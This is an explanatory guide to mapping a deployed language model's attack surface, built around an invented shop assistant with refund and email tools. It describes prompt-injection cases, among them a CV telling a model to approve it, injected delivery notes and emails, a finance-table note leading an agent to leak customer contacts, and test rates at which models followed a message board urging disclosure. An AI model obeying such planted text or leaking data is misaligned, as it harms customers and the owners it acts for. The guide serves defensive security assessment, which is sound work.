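# Mapping the attack surface of a deployed language model: inputs, training data, dependencies and permissions

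## What an attack surface is, and what a deployed model consists of

The attack surface of a computer system consists of all the points where an outsider can put something into the system, get something out of it or make it act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *attack surface* similarly defines it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Security engineers list these points so that they know what to test, guard and switch off.

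The idea of an attack surface dates from the early 2000s, when it was usually applied to operating systems. It also applies to deployed language models. A large complication is that a model takes in instructions and data as the same kind of text, so anyone who can get text to it may be able to use whatever it can use. A map of the attack surface therefore has to cover what can reach the model, what it can access, and the paths between them.

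### Counting exposed features

Product teams at Microsoft wanted to know how much more secure their next release was than the current one. Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, reports that nobody could tell them, including the academics he consulted. He therefore counted exposed features, which was easier. He reviewed old vulnerabilities to see where attackers had got in, and identified 17 kinds of exposed feature in Windows, including open network sockets, services that run by default, an enabled guest account and files with weak access permissions. He gave each kind a weight between 0.1 and 1.0 based on the severity of the threat it posed. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and its successor, Windows Server 2003, scored 173.9, about half. Adding the optional web server to Server 2003 raised its score only to 188.8.

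Howard explained that the figure measured "attackability", the number of features open to attack, and not the quality of the code behind them. He noted that all banks are subject to attack, which does not mean that all banks are flawed. The figure could not be used to compare dissimilar products. A team could also cheat by routing many functions through a single entry point, which would lower the count without improving security.

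Howard, Pincus and Wing formalized the concept in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They modelled both the system and its attacker as state machines and described the surface along three dimensions: the processes and data an attacker targets or uses, the channels and protocols that lead to them, and the access rights that apply. They chose this approach over counting bugs because a count of known bugs misses the unknown ones and treats a trivial bug the same as a ruinous one, which is still true. They too claimed only a relative measure, for comparing two systems in the same environment, and called it a first step.

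Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing then narrowed down which resources to count. They included methods (code that an outsider can invoke), channels (connections an outsider can open) and untrusted data (items an outsider can write and the system later reads), but only where an attacker could use them to do damage. They weighted each resource by its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it. Code therefore weighs more if it runs with full administrator rights, and an entry point weighs less if it requires a login that is hard to get.

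Developers no longer use these scores, but they still follow the practices behind them. In his 2004 article *Attack Surface*, Howard advised developers to trace every entry point through a diagram of the system's data flows, note what privilege a person needs to use it, and start with the anonymous ones, because an attacker who can use an administrators-only entry point already has administrator privileges. This advice works well for a language model, but a raw count of entry points works badly, because a chat box with several tools behind it puts many functions behind one entry point, as Howard's cheat does, even when its developers aren't trying to lower the count.

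### The parts of a deployment

A deployment is a model together with the software, data, tools and accounts it runs with. The model is a trained network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Its context is all the input it receives when producing an answer. The context usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the owner's standing instructions.

The harness is an ordinary program around the model that assembles the context, runs tool calls and returns the results. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as reading an order or sending an email. The harness keeps a text list of these tools, called the tool manifest, with a description and parameters for each. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's platform inserts tool definitions into the system message, so a tool's description reaches the model the same way as the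 owner's instructions.

Many deployments add retrieval, which searches a collection of documents and places the passages it finds in the context, and memory, which carries over notes from earlier conversations. The last part is credentials, the keys and accounts that tools use to access other systems. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of the company's map of AI risks, has a similar inventory and adds two parts that owners easily forget: any auxiliary model, such as a safety classifier that screens messages, and the code that displays the answer. If that code renders the model's output in a browser without cleaning it first, the output can run as a script on the customer's machine.

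The shop assistant is a deployment invented as a worked example. It answers customers of an online shop and has six tools.

| Tool | What it does | Text it brings into the context |
|---|---|---|
| search_help | Searches the shop's help articles | Articles by staff |
| read_reviews | Fetches reviews of a product | Whatever reviewers wrote |
| get_order | Looks up an order | The order, with the delivery note the customer typed into it |
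| read_mailbox | Opens the shop's incoming email | Messages from anyone who has the address |
| send_email | Sends a message from the shop's address | A confirmation |
| issue_refund | Pays money back on an order | A confirmation |

Five of its inputs are untrusted sources, meaning that someone the owner does not vouch for can write their content: customer chat, incoming email, product reviews, delivery notes and the memory of past conversations. Memory is untrusted because customers supplied much of its content. The staff-written help articles are a sixth, trusted source. Only send_email and issue_refund are consequential actions, meaning tool calls that change something outside the conversation or send data out.

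### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a customer's mug has arrived broken.

1. The customer says so in the chat and gives the order number.
2. The harness puts together the system prompt, the tool manifest, any notes from memory and the new message, and sends the whole to the model.
3. The model produces a structured request in place of a reply. It contains the name get_order and the order number.
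4. The harness picks up the request and looks up the order in the shop's database, using the shop's own credential.
5. The harness adds the order to the context as text and sends everything to the model again. The delivery note comes along with the rest of the record.
6. The model produces a second request, this time for issue_refund. The harness runs it and the money moves.
7. The confirmation goes back into the context, the model writes a reply, and the harness shows it to the customer.

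Developers' documentation describes the same loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a request, other code carries the request out, and the model sees only the tool's description and the result. This helps a defender because every action has to pass through ordinary software, where an ordinary check can stop it. That software may not be the owner's, though. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and several searches can run within a single request before the owner's harness sees any of them.

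Steps 5 and 6 deserve a second look because, by the time the model requests a refund, its context holds a note that a customer typed at the checkout, and nothing in the loop marks that note as less authoritative than the rest. Read-only tools therefore matter too. In the shop, read_mailbox changes nothing, but it lets anyone with an email address put text into the context. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count both low-risk reads and high-consequence writes as tool invocations, and say that both need authorisation.

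### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its owner did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model, such as a customer in a chat, writes the text. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material the model reads while doing another task, and the person who wrote it may have no access to the deployment. David C describes a recruitment system that scores CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies.

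The comparison in that title explains why the problem is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the typed value separately, so that the database never interprets the value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the product review as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next. Developers can tag the untrusted parts, train models to prioritize the owner's instructions, or screen for suspicious text. David C regards all of these as ways to reduce the risk, and doubts that prompt injection will ever have a cure like the one for SQL injection. On a map of the attack surface, a filtered source is therefore still an entry point.

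The practical harm from prompt injection is less clear than its reputation suggests. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, ranked it first for the third year running in its August 2026 list of risks for language model applications, a ranking that reflects what practitioners worry about. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out that recorded incidents remain relatively few.

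Sources also differ on what counts as indirect prompt injection. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, teaching material from a web security company, includes poisoned training data. The two are better kept apart when mapping an attack surface, because poisoned training data alters the model before anyone uses it, while an injected email has an effect only when it, or something derived from it, enters the context.

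### The confused deputy

An injected instruction would be little more than a nuisance if the model could only write text, but it can make a model with tools spend money. Long before language models, security engineers called a program in this situation a confused deputy, meaning that it holds authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, the program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file,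 but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse all writes to the system directory, because some users may have a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would need updating forever. The code was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the compiler gained its extra permission. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission attached to it. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler does not need to use its own permission.

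*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions, where U is a user, D is a deputy and (o, r) is a privilege, meaning a right r over an object o. U does not hold (o, r), D does hold it, U sends D a request, and D exercises (o, r) as a consequence. Read literally, this definition is too broad, because no customer has the right to pay money out of the shop's account, so every proper refund would qualify. The definition works only if a user's privileges include whatever the user is entitled to have the deputy do, and someone has to write those entitlements down.

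*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a narrower definition for agents, in which a logged-in user lacks permission for a resource and the agent uses its own permission to access it for them. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them with its own access to the personnel database. This definition excludes the author of an injected email, who never logged in. The four-part definition can include that author if an email counts as a request, which it should for a model with a mailbox tool.

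David C thinks the classical flaw can be fixed but that language models are "inherently confusable". Parts of Hardy's fix still work in the software around the model. If the program already has the order number, OpenAI advises developers to leave it out of the refund tool's parameters and supply it in code. The advice is about reliability, but it also has the effect Hardy wanted, because text in the context can then no longer change which order is refunded.

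### Why reach is transitive

An outsider who can steer a model may also be able to use its tools. *LLMs in Applications*, a guide from the software security testing firm Include Security, calls this a transitive relationship and concludes that what an attacker can reach depends largely on what the model can access. PortSwigger tells owners to treat any interface they give to a model as open to the public. David C similarly defines the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

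Transitive reach is an upper bound, because an injection can fail and a tool can enforce its own limits. An assessor can lower it given evidence of limits that software enforces, but an instruction in a prompt does not count as such evidence. An example from Include Security is a support chatbot that resets customers' access tokens. In the weak design, only a sentence in the system prompt forbids resetting another customer's token. In the better design, the model supplies only the name of the action, and the request carries the customer's own login in a field the model cannot write to. A customer who steers the model gains nothing, since they could have made the same request without it. Even this design leaves a gap if the chatbot also reads third-party documents, whose text could trigger a reset of the customer's own token. Include Security recommends having the customer confirm the action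 outside the model, which covers that case.

Reach can also extend through stored text. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a graph of who passed authority to whom from a graph of where content came from and where it can flow. An email inbox appears in both because the agent needs permission to read it and it is a source of other people's instructions. Memory can extend reach over time, since text that the shop assistant saves from one conversation may appear in the context of another weeks later.

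David C passes on a strict rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the shop assistant would lose issue_refund as soon as it opened a stranger's email. That would close the attack path, but the assistant could no longer read a complaint and settle it in one go.

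## Setting the scope and choosing the evidence

PortSwigger teaches a three-step method for mapping a model's attack surface. The tester first identifies the model's inputs, both direct ones such as the prompt and indirect ones such as training data. The tester then works out which data and APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) the model can access, and finally probes for vulnerabilities. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents (models that work through a task in several steps with tools), follows much the same order. It identifies the attack surfaces, matches established attack methods to them, then runs the attacks in individual scenarios.

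PortSwigger's steps suit a tester who starts with nothing but the chat window. An owner, or an assessor whom the owner has authorised, can see far more, and the order of work grows accordingly:

1. Fix the scope: which deployment, which version and how much the assessor may see.
2. List the inputs that reach the model while it runs.
3. List the data that shaped the model.
4. List the dependencies, meaning the software, models and services the deployment is built from.
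5. List what the model can reach, with the effective permission behind each tool (what a call can really do).
6. Ask the model to describe its tools, and compare its answer with the list.
7. Test the authorisation checks against false claims of authority.
8. Join the lists into attack paths and check the result.

Items 2 to 4 expand PortSwigger's first step. Training data gets its own list because the people who can change it are different from those who can email the shop, and they act at a different time. PortSwigger's three steps do not include dependencies. The model's own description comes late because an assessor who has already read the tool manifest can spot errors in the description.

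### Which deployment and which version

Two copies of the shop assistant can run the same model and still have different attack surfaces, because one has issue_refund and the other doesn't. The scope therefore has to name one deployment at one version, not just the model. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) recommend that every test report include the agent's version, its tool manifest and hashes of its prompts and policies. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. It changes when the text changes, so a later reader can tell whether the system prompt is still the one the assessor read. They also suggest that an agent write a signed record of its policy hash, tool list and settings each time it starts. If the shop's harness does this, the assessor can copy most of the scope statement from that record.

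If the shop calls the model by a general name, the developer can point that name at a newer model while everything around it stays the same. The record should therefore give the exact dated version where the developer offers one.

The boundary of a deployment is harder to define. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), another review of attacks on agents, extends the security boundary from the model to the workflow around it. That is right, but a workflow has no obvious edge, because the shop's mailbox can exchange messages with any mail server in the world. A workable rule is to include any component that can put text into the context or that a tool call can change, and to stop at systems that another organisation runs. The map then shows the connection and names the organisation, so the payment company behind issue_refund gets one line. Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly leave the compromise of closed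 model providers out of their review, though they acknowledge it as a systemic risk.

### Deployments nobody registered

A company's register of its AI systems usually lists the ones that went through a formal project. The others leave traces elsewhere:

- Invoices and expense claims show payments to model providers.
- Records of outgoing network traffic show which machines contact those providers.
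- A search of the company's source code turns up the providers' software libraries and access keys.
- The administrator's page for the company's email and file storage lists outside applications to which staff have granted access.

Each of these sources can miss some models. A model that runs on the company's own hardware generates no provider invoices and no traffic to a provider. A helpdesk product that gained an AI feature in its last update may look the same as before, so the assessor has to ask its vendor.

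If someone on the shop's marketing team has connected a personal AI assistant to the shop's mailbox, that assistant is a second deployment and needs its own map. It shares no code with the shop assistant and isn't mentioned in the shop assistant's documents, but it reads the same mail from strangers and may be able to send replies.

### Code or chat window

An assessor who has only the chat window can discover tools but cannot show that there are no others, so a tool's absence from the resulting list is very weak evidence that the system lacks it. With access to the code and configuration, the assessor can list every tool in the manifest and then check how each one behaves.

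An assessor has perhaps two weeks, while an attacker can keep trying for months. Some owners still prefer to withhold the code because an attacker wouldn't have it, which is a weak reason given this difference in time. Owners also can't rely on the manifest staying secret. The 2026 list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) includes hidden context exposure, which covers system prompts, tool schemas and other text that the model receives but users are not supposed to see. According to *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, developers should assume that outsiders can discover this text. For that reason, an assessor may as well have it from the start.

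Often the owner bought the harness and has no source code to show. The assessor should then ask for the manifest, the configuration and the logs, in that order. The manifest comes first because it is short and narrows what the assessor needs to learn from the other two.

### Who knows what

No single party can complete the map. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, divides responsibility for security among model developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses, outside parties such as merchants and websites, and users. Each has different access to and control over the parts of an agent. The brief concerns responsibility, but parties also tend to know more about the parts they control.

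The model developer knows what went into the training data and how it trained the model to handle conflicting instructions, but not that the shop gave the model a refund tool. The harness supplier knows how its program assembles the context and what it logs. The deployer, here the shop, knows which credentials the tools use and what limits it has set on them. Users know what they have connected and approved, which matters because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, the potential damage grows with the permissions they grant. The shop's customers grant no permissions, so the users to ask are staff, including the one in marketing.

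The assessor should send questions to tool suppliers on the first day, because they can take weeks to answer. A compromised tool can run malicious code and inject text into the context, and an agent may inherit weaknesses from its tools that the AI developer doesn't know about. If a supplier never replies, the assessor should record that on the map, because a blank could be mistaken for "nothing to report".

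### Ranking the evidence

Sources about the same deployment often disagree. According to the shop's handbook, refunds stop at £50. The code contains no such limit, and the model tells a customer that it cannot issue refunds at all. An assessor needs to decide in advance which to believe:

1. code and configuration
2. account records, meaning the permissions that each outside service has attached to the credential a tool uses
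3. logs
4. documents
5. the model's own account

Code and configuration come first because they determine what the deployment can do, including things it has not yet done. This is true only of the version that is running, which is another reason to record hashes.

The account record, though, is better evidence of what a credential permits than the code is. The code behind get_order might only read orders, while the key it uses could also delete them. Anyone who finds another way to use that key could then delete orders too.

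Logs record what happened, so a single entry can disprove a claim that something is impossible, but even a year without such an entry doesn't prove the claim. The Frontier Model Forum regards the harness as the natural place for logging, since an agent's actions pass through it. Tools that run on the model provider's servers are an exception, and calls to them may never reach the owner's log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that logs should be kept on a separate machine where neither the agent nor its tools can alter them. If the shop assistant can write to its own log files, an injected instruction could cause it to alter the evidence.

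Documents record what somebody intended when they wrote them, so they are poor evidence of what the system does but the best evidence of what it is supposed to do. For example, an assessor needs the handbook to know that the missing £50 limit is a mistake.

The model's account comes last because it is text generated by the component under examination. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have a rule for scoring tests that also applies to an inventory: "Never let the system under test grade itself." To score tests, they prefer fixed checks on tool requests, changed files and network traffic.

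An assessor can learn more about some parts of a deployment than others by reading its configuration. The Forum describes failures in the model and harness as probabilistic and hard to predict, whereas conventional fixed controls work well on tool access and the environment where tools run. An assessor can therefore confirm from the configuration that a tool has no network access, but has to test whether the model ignores instructions in a product review, and the model may still fail after passing repeated tests.

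Published research is also evidence, but it shows what attackers can do in general. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade it from A, for peer-reviewed work with formal proofs or reproducible materials, to D, for industry reports. They grade the evidence for attacks on tools and retrieval mostly A or B. The evidence for defences against threats that spread between agents is largely C, which means preprints, so a supplier who promises such a defence should expect more questions.

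### An early attempt at reading first

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024), in *LLM Platform Security*, made an early systematic attempt at this kind of work. They examined 268 plugins available in OpenAI's ChatGPT plugin store on 6 June 2023. These plugins were add-ons that let the model call other companies' services. The researchers downloaded each plugin's manifest and API specification, then noted by hand what it did, what data it collected and whether users had to link an account. They installed and tested a plugin only if it looked capable of one of the attacks on their list. They revised the list when they found a new kind of attack or learned that one they had imagined would not work.

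The researchers organised the attack surface by pairs of parties: plugins and users, plugins and the platform, and plugins and other plugins. They counted 35 plugins with the potential to harvest users' data and 12 that could capture requests meant for another plugin. They stress that these capabilities may result from bugs or careless design.

The ChatGPT plugin AMZPRO shows why it is important both to read a plugin's description and to test the plugin. AMZPRO helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, and its own description instructed ChatGPT to always reply in English. Reading that description was enough to show that the plugin's author was giving the model instructions, but not whether the model followed them. Iqbal and colleagues enabled the plugin without using it and found that ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, whatever language the user wrote in.

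The plugins ran on their developers' servers, so the researchers could read each plugin's declarations but not the code that handled the data. Most owners who use outside tool servers are in the same position today. OpenAI has since replaced plugins, but the order of work can stay the same.

### What to record for each entry

Each entry on the map should answer the same few questions. For the delivery note in the shop, it might look like this:

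| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Delivery note, which get_order returns with the order |
| Who can write to it | Anyone who places an order |
| What it touches | The context of any conversation that looks up the order, and from there send_email and issue_refund |
| Evidence | Checkout code has a free-text field; harness code passes the whole record to the model; a test order confirmed both |
| Date checked | 1 December 2026, with the harness version and prompt hash |
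| Owner | Head of the orders team |

The second field is the easiest to get wrong, because assessors can be tempted to record where the text is stored instead of who wrote it. A stranger typed the delivery note, but it looks internal because it is stored in the shop's own database, behind the shop's login.

The entry should name the file, account page or log used as evidence, so that someone else can repeat the check. It should also distinguish "checked and found none" from "did not check". The date matters because prompts, tools and models change often, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise owners to treat a new prompt or tool like any other change to a live system. The owner of the entry should be whoever would hear first about such a change, which is often not the person who runs the AI project.

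### Comparing the map with public checklists

Public checklists help to find missing entries after the first ones are written, but they work less well as a starting point. People who begin with a checklist tend to stop once they have filled it in, and no public checklist includes delivery notes.

OWASP (2026) published its current Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. Prompt injection is first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs) third. Supply chain is fourth, and data and model poisoning is fifth. Unbounded consumption (use of the model without limits on volume or cost) is sixth, misinformation seventh and hidden context exposure eighth. Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations of text that a retrieval system searches, are ninth, and improper output handling is tenth.

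The list is a ranking, and OWASP's September 2026 announcement describes how the project tested practitioners' opinions against thousands of real incidents. The two did not always agree. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to defend against it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be true, but the same argument could explain away almost any gap between practitioners' concerns and the recorded incidents.

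The order of the list hardly matters for mapping. Improper output handling comes last, but the map still needs an entry for the code that displays the shop assistant's answers. A bigger drawback is that the list describes what can go wrong but not where, and a map needs locations. OWASP's single entry for prompt injection corresponds to five untrusted sources in the shop, and misinformation has no particular location.

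*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, is a companion list for agents in which six of the ten entries cite a named incident. It covers poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, failures that cascade through automated systems, and polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. It has no separate entry for training data.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit research organisation, is now at version 2026.07. It groups techniques under 16 tactics by the attacker's aim, such as reconnaissance, initial access or exfiltration (getting stolen data out). It also labels techniques by the kind of system they affect and by their maturity (feasible, demonstrated or realized). The maturity label is useful for deciding what to test first. Grouping by aim is awkward for an inventory, because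 a reader can't look up an input such as a product review. It works better later, for describing the steps of an attack path. In October 2025, MITRE added a tactic for attackers who move from one system to another, with a warning that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun come closest to an inventory, because they organise entry points by stage of processing. Their architecture diagram numbers ten attack surfaces. The accompanying table has eight rows and omits those numbers, but it is more practical because it lists the usual preconditions for each kind of attack and where the effects persist. They also note that OWASP's 2025 edition had no dedicated category for memory or for communication between agents, and that ATLAS had no direct equivalent for attacks that spread from agent to agent. OWASP's 2026 edition partly fills its gap,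 since its entry on vectors and embeddings also covers AI memory.

The differences are easier to see with particular components. ATLAS is absent from this table because it does not sort by component.

| Component | OWASP, LLM applications 2026 | OWASP, agentic applications | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack | Prompt and content |
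| Notes in memory | Vector and embedding weaknesses, in part | Memory and context poisoning | State and memory |
| Training data | Data and model poisoning | No entry of its own | Supply chain |
| Refund tool's credential | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse | API and cloud |
| Messages from another agent | No entry of its own | Insecure inter-agent communication | Multi-agent |
| Code that displays the answer | Improper output handling | No entry of its own | No row of its own |
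| Person who approves actions | Misinformation, in part | Human-agent trust exploitation | No row of its own |

An assessor who wants only two lists should use the two from OWASP, because together they cover every row. OWASP also offers an open crosswalk that links its guidance to other security frameworks, which saves work for a company that already reports against one of them.

Checklists also reflect what researchers choose to study. In *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that prompt injection and tool hijacking still dominate the literature, while existing benchmarks underrepresent risks that build up over long tasks or depend on stored state. They model agent security as an interaction of information flow, delegated authority and persistent state. This suggests three questions to ask about every component, whether or not a checklist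 mentions it: what text passes through it, whose authority does it act with, and what does it store? For example, send_email stores messages in the sent folder. If read_mailbox can open that folder, text that the assistant wrote under one customer's influence can re-enter its context while it is helping another.

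## Listing the inputs that reach the model while it runs

Almost everything in the context passes through the harness, so the assessor starts the list of inputs at the harness function that sends requests to the model. The assessor sets the harness to log one complete request for each kind of conversation the deployment handles. For the shop assistant, these might be a question about a kettle, a complaint about an order and an email from a stranger. The assessor then reads each request and works out which line of code added each passage and where that code got the text.

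An input usually comes from another program, and the assessor should trace it back until they reach a person. The delivery note, for example, comes through get_order from the orders database, where it was saved after a customer entered it at the checkout. Where the code is hard to follow, the assessor can type a harmless made-up word into a field and search the logged requests for it. If the word appears, the field is an input. If it doesn't, the field may still be one, because the harness might fetch it only in conversations the assessor didn't try.

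When a web search tool runs on the model provider's servers, the log may not show the pages it finds, so the entry for that tool has to be "any web page".

### Three questions about each input

The assessor asks who can write to each input, whether anyone has verified the writer, and how long the text lasts.

The answer to the first question should name the widest group with access, including people who never use the deployment. For this reason, Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the malicious content provider as a separate kind of attacker, one who puts text on a website or in a document and waits for someone else's agent to fetch it.

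Verification identifies the account an input came from, but it doesn't show that the input is safe. A logged-in customer can still type hostile text, and an attacker who takes over a supplier's email account can write from an address that passes every check. Verification is still worth recording because it makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker and gives the owner an account to block.

An attacker doesn't have to be present if the injected text persists. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, an injected prompt lasts for the session, a poisoned document lasts as long as the index that holds it, and corrupted memory lasts as long as the memory is kept. Someone who injects text through the chat window therefore has to do it again in the next conversation, while a planted document can stay in the index for months before a question causes the system to retrieve it.

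### What each channel brings in

User messages are one input, and the harness often adds details to them, such as the customer's display name or the page they were viewing. The display name also belongs on the list because the customer chose it.

An uploaded file can contain more than a person sees when they open it. A PDF can hold comments, document properties and text in the same colour as the page, and the program that extracts its text may pass all of this to the model. The assessor should compare the extracted text with the visible page. Models also read words in photographs, and a filter for typed text will miss those words. The person who uploads a file may not have written it, as when an employee uploads a supplier's invoice.

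A web page often contains material from several authors. In a post on prompt injection defences, Anthropic says that any page, embedded document, advertisement or dynamically loaded script could carry instructions to an agent that uses a browser. Restricting the agent to approved sites therefore gives only partial protection, because an approved newspaper still runs other companies' advertisements and may print readers' comments.

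An email's subject line, sender display name, quoted thread and attachments may all enter the model's context. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes can compromise every susceptible agent that summarises it.

A tool result is only as trustworthy as the least trusted text in it. Error messages count as results, and they often repeat the input that caused the error. (A tool's description also enters the context, but its supplier writes it, so it belongs with the dependencies.)

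Messages from other agents carry whatever those agents have read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which agents doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, where posts urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but the older model's result justifies listing messages from other agents as an input. The shop assistant has no formal connection to other agents, though customers' own AI assistants may well write to its mailbox.

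### When the label misleads

An input listed as "internal database" can contain text written by outsiders, because any website form that saves to the database lets them write to it. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance table in which people outside the company fill in a column of notes on adjustments. An analyst makes an ordinary request for an agent to reconcile the quarter's figures, and the database works normally, but the agent follows an instruction in one of the notes and puts customers' contact details in the report.

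The assessor should assign a trust level to each field, because a single row can contain both a price set by staff and a comment from a stranger. Column descriptions and other metadata also need trust levels if the agent reads them.

It is easier to misjudge how far to trust memory, because the model writes the notes and the stored record lists the assistant as the author. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant about a kettle, and the assistant reads the reviews and then saves a note about what the customer wants. The reviews were in the context at the time and may have shaped the note. The harness has no record of which passage influenced which word, so the safe rule is to trust a note no more than the least trusted text in the context when the model wrote it.

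If a moderator deletes a malicious review, the notes that the assistant made while reading it remain. Ling and colleagues call for "provenance-aware state management", which in this case would mean saving each note with a list of the sources that were in the context when the assistant wrote it. The shop could then find and delete every note that the review might have influenced.

The assessor should also find out whose conversations a note can enter. If the harness stores each customer's notes separately, a hostile customer can mostly affect only their own later conversations, but if all conversations share one memory, that customer can affect everyone's.

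### Retrieval indexes

A retrieval system works from a copy of its documents. An indexing program splits them into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. The retriever converts each question in the same way and finds the nearest passages, and the harness adds their text to the context. Who can add documents to the index and who can retrieve them are separate questions.

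To answer the first question, the assessor reads the indexing program's configuration and lists every folder, wiki, website and ticket queue it copies from. Anyone who can edit one of these sources can write to the index. The shop's help articles are a trusted source, but if the help site let customers comment under them and the program copied whole pages, the comments would enter the index under the same label. The assessor can catch this with little effort by reading a few dozen stored passages.

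According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, poisoning a public source may take no special access, while poisoning a closed collection usually takes an insider. A few planted documents can be enough to steer answers on a chosen subject. A large collection offers little protection, because the retriever returns only the nearest passages and a planted one competes only with others on the same subject. The damage is also hard to notice, because the owner's routine checks probably use common questions, which won't retrieve a document planted for a rare one. An attacker can also exploit the search itself by crafting text whose embedding lies close to those of unrelated questions.

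Dehghantanha and Homayoun place the system prompt, the indexing program and the store of a company's own documents in the trusted computing base, the parts whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. Many companies guard the prompt closely but let much of their staff edit the wiki, whose pages may be in that document store.

The second question is whether retrieval enforces each user's access rights. The original files have permissions, but the index holds copies, and the program that builds it often runs under an account that can open every file. Unless the index also stores the permissions and the retriever applies them, any user can receive any passage. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare this to insecure direct object reference, a web flaw that lets a user open someone else's record by changing a number in an address. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in databases.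 When an agent connects through one shared account, the database cannot identify the user making the request, so it cannot apply that user's limits.

An assessor can test whether retrieval respects access rights by asking the same question from two accounts with different rights and comparing the retrieved passages in the log. Comparing the answers is not enough, because the model may receive a restricted passage and not mention it. The assessor should then withdraw one account's right to a document and time how long the document's passages keep appearing in that account's retrievals.

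The shop's help articles are public, so its index doesn't need access restrictions. It would need them if someone added the staff guide to spotting refund fraud.

### The shop assistant's inputs

| Input | Who can write to it | Is the writer verified? | How long the text lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | Anyone who opens the chat | Only if logged in | The conversation, longer if memory keeps it |
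| Incoming email and attachments | Anyone who has the address | No | Until staff delete it |
| Product reviews | Anyone with a shop account | Email address only | Until a moderator removes it |
| Delivery notes | Anyone who places an order | Payment only | As long as the order record, several years |
| Memory | The assistant, under the influence of anything in its context | No | Until the note expires |
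| Help articles | Support staff | Staff login | Until the next revision |

A first pass usually misses the delivery notes. An assessor working from the tool manifest reads that get_order "looks up an order" and writes down "orders database, internal". The assessor discovers the mistake only after opening a real order and going through its fields. The shop's software generates the order number and the status, and staff set the price, but the customer types the name, the address and the delivery note, which has room for a paragraph.

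The note matters even though its author is usually the customer in the chat, who could type the same words there, because the shop may screen chat messages but not tool results. The author may also be absent from the conversation, as when someone places an order as a gift and the recipient asks the assistant about it.

### Success rates by channel

Developers and security companies now publish how often injections succeed on each surface, meaning each way the agent works: writing code, using a browser, operating a computer through its screen, or calling tools as the shop assistant does.

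*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met set criteria for concealing it, so the figures leave out attacks that worked but that a user might have spotted. But competitors could see the whole conversation, unlike a stranger emailing the shop.

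Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on others at rates of 44% to 81%, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. An assessor who reuses attacks that beat a weak model may therefore overestimate how robust a stronger model is. Model family and training method predicted robustness better than general capability did, so a more capable model is not necessarily more robust.

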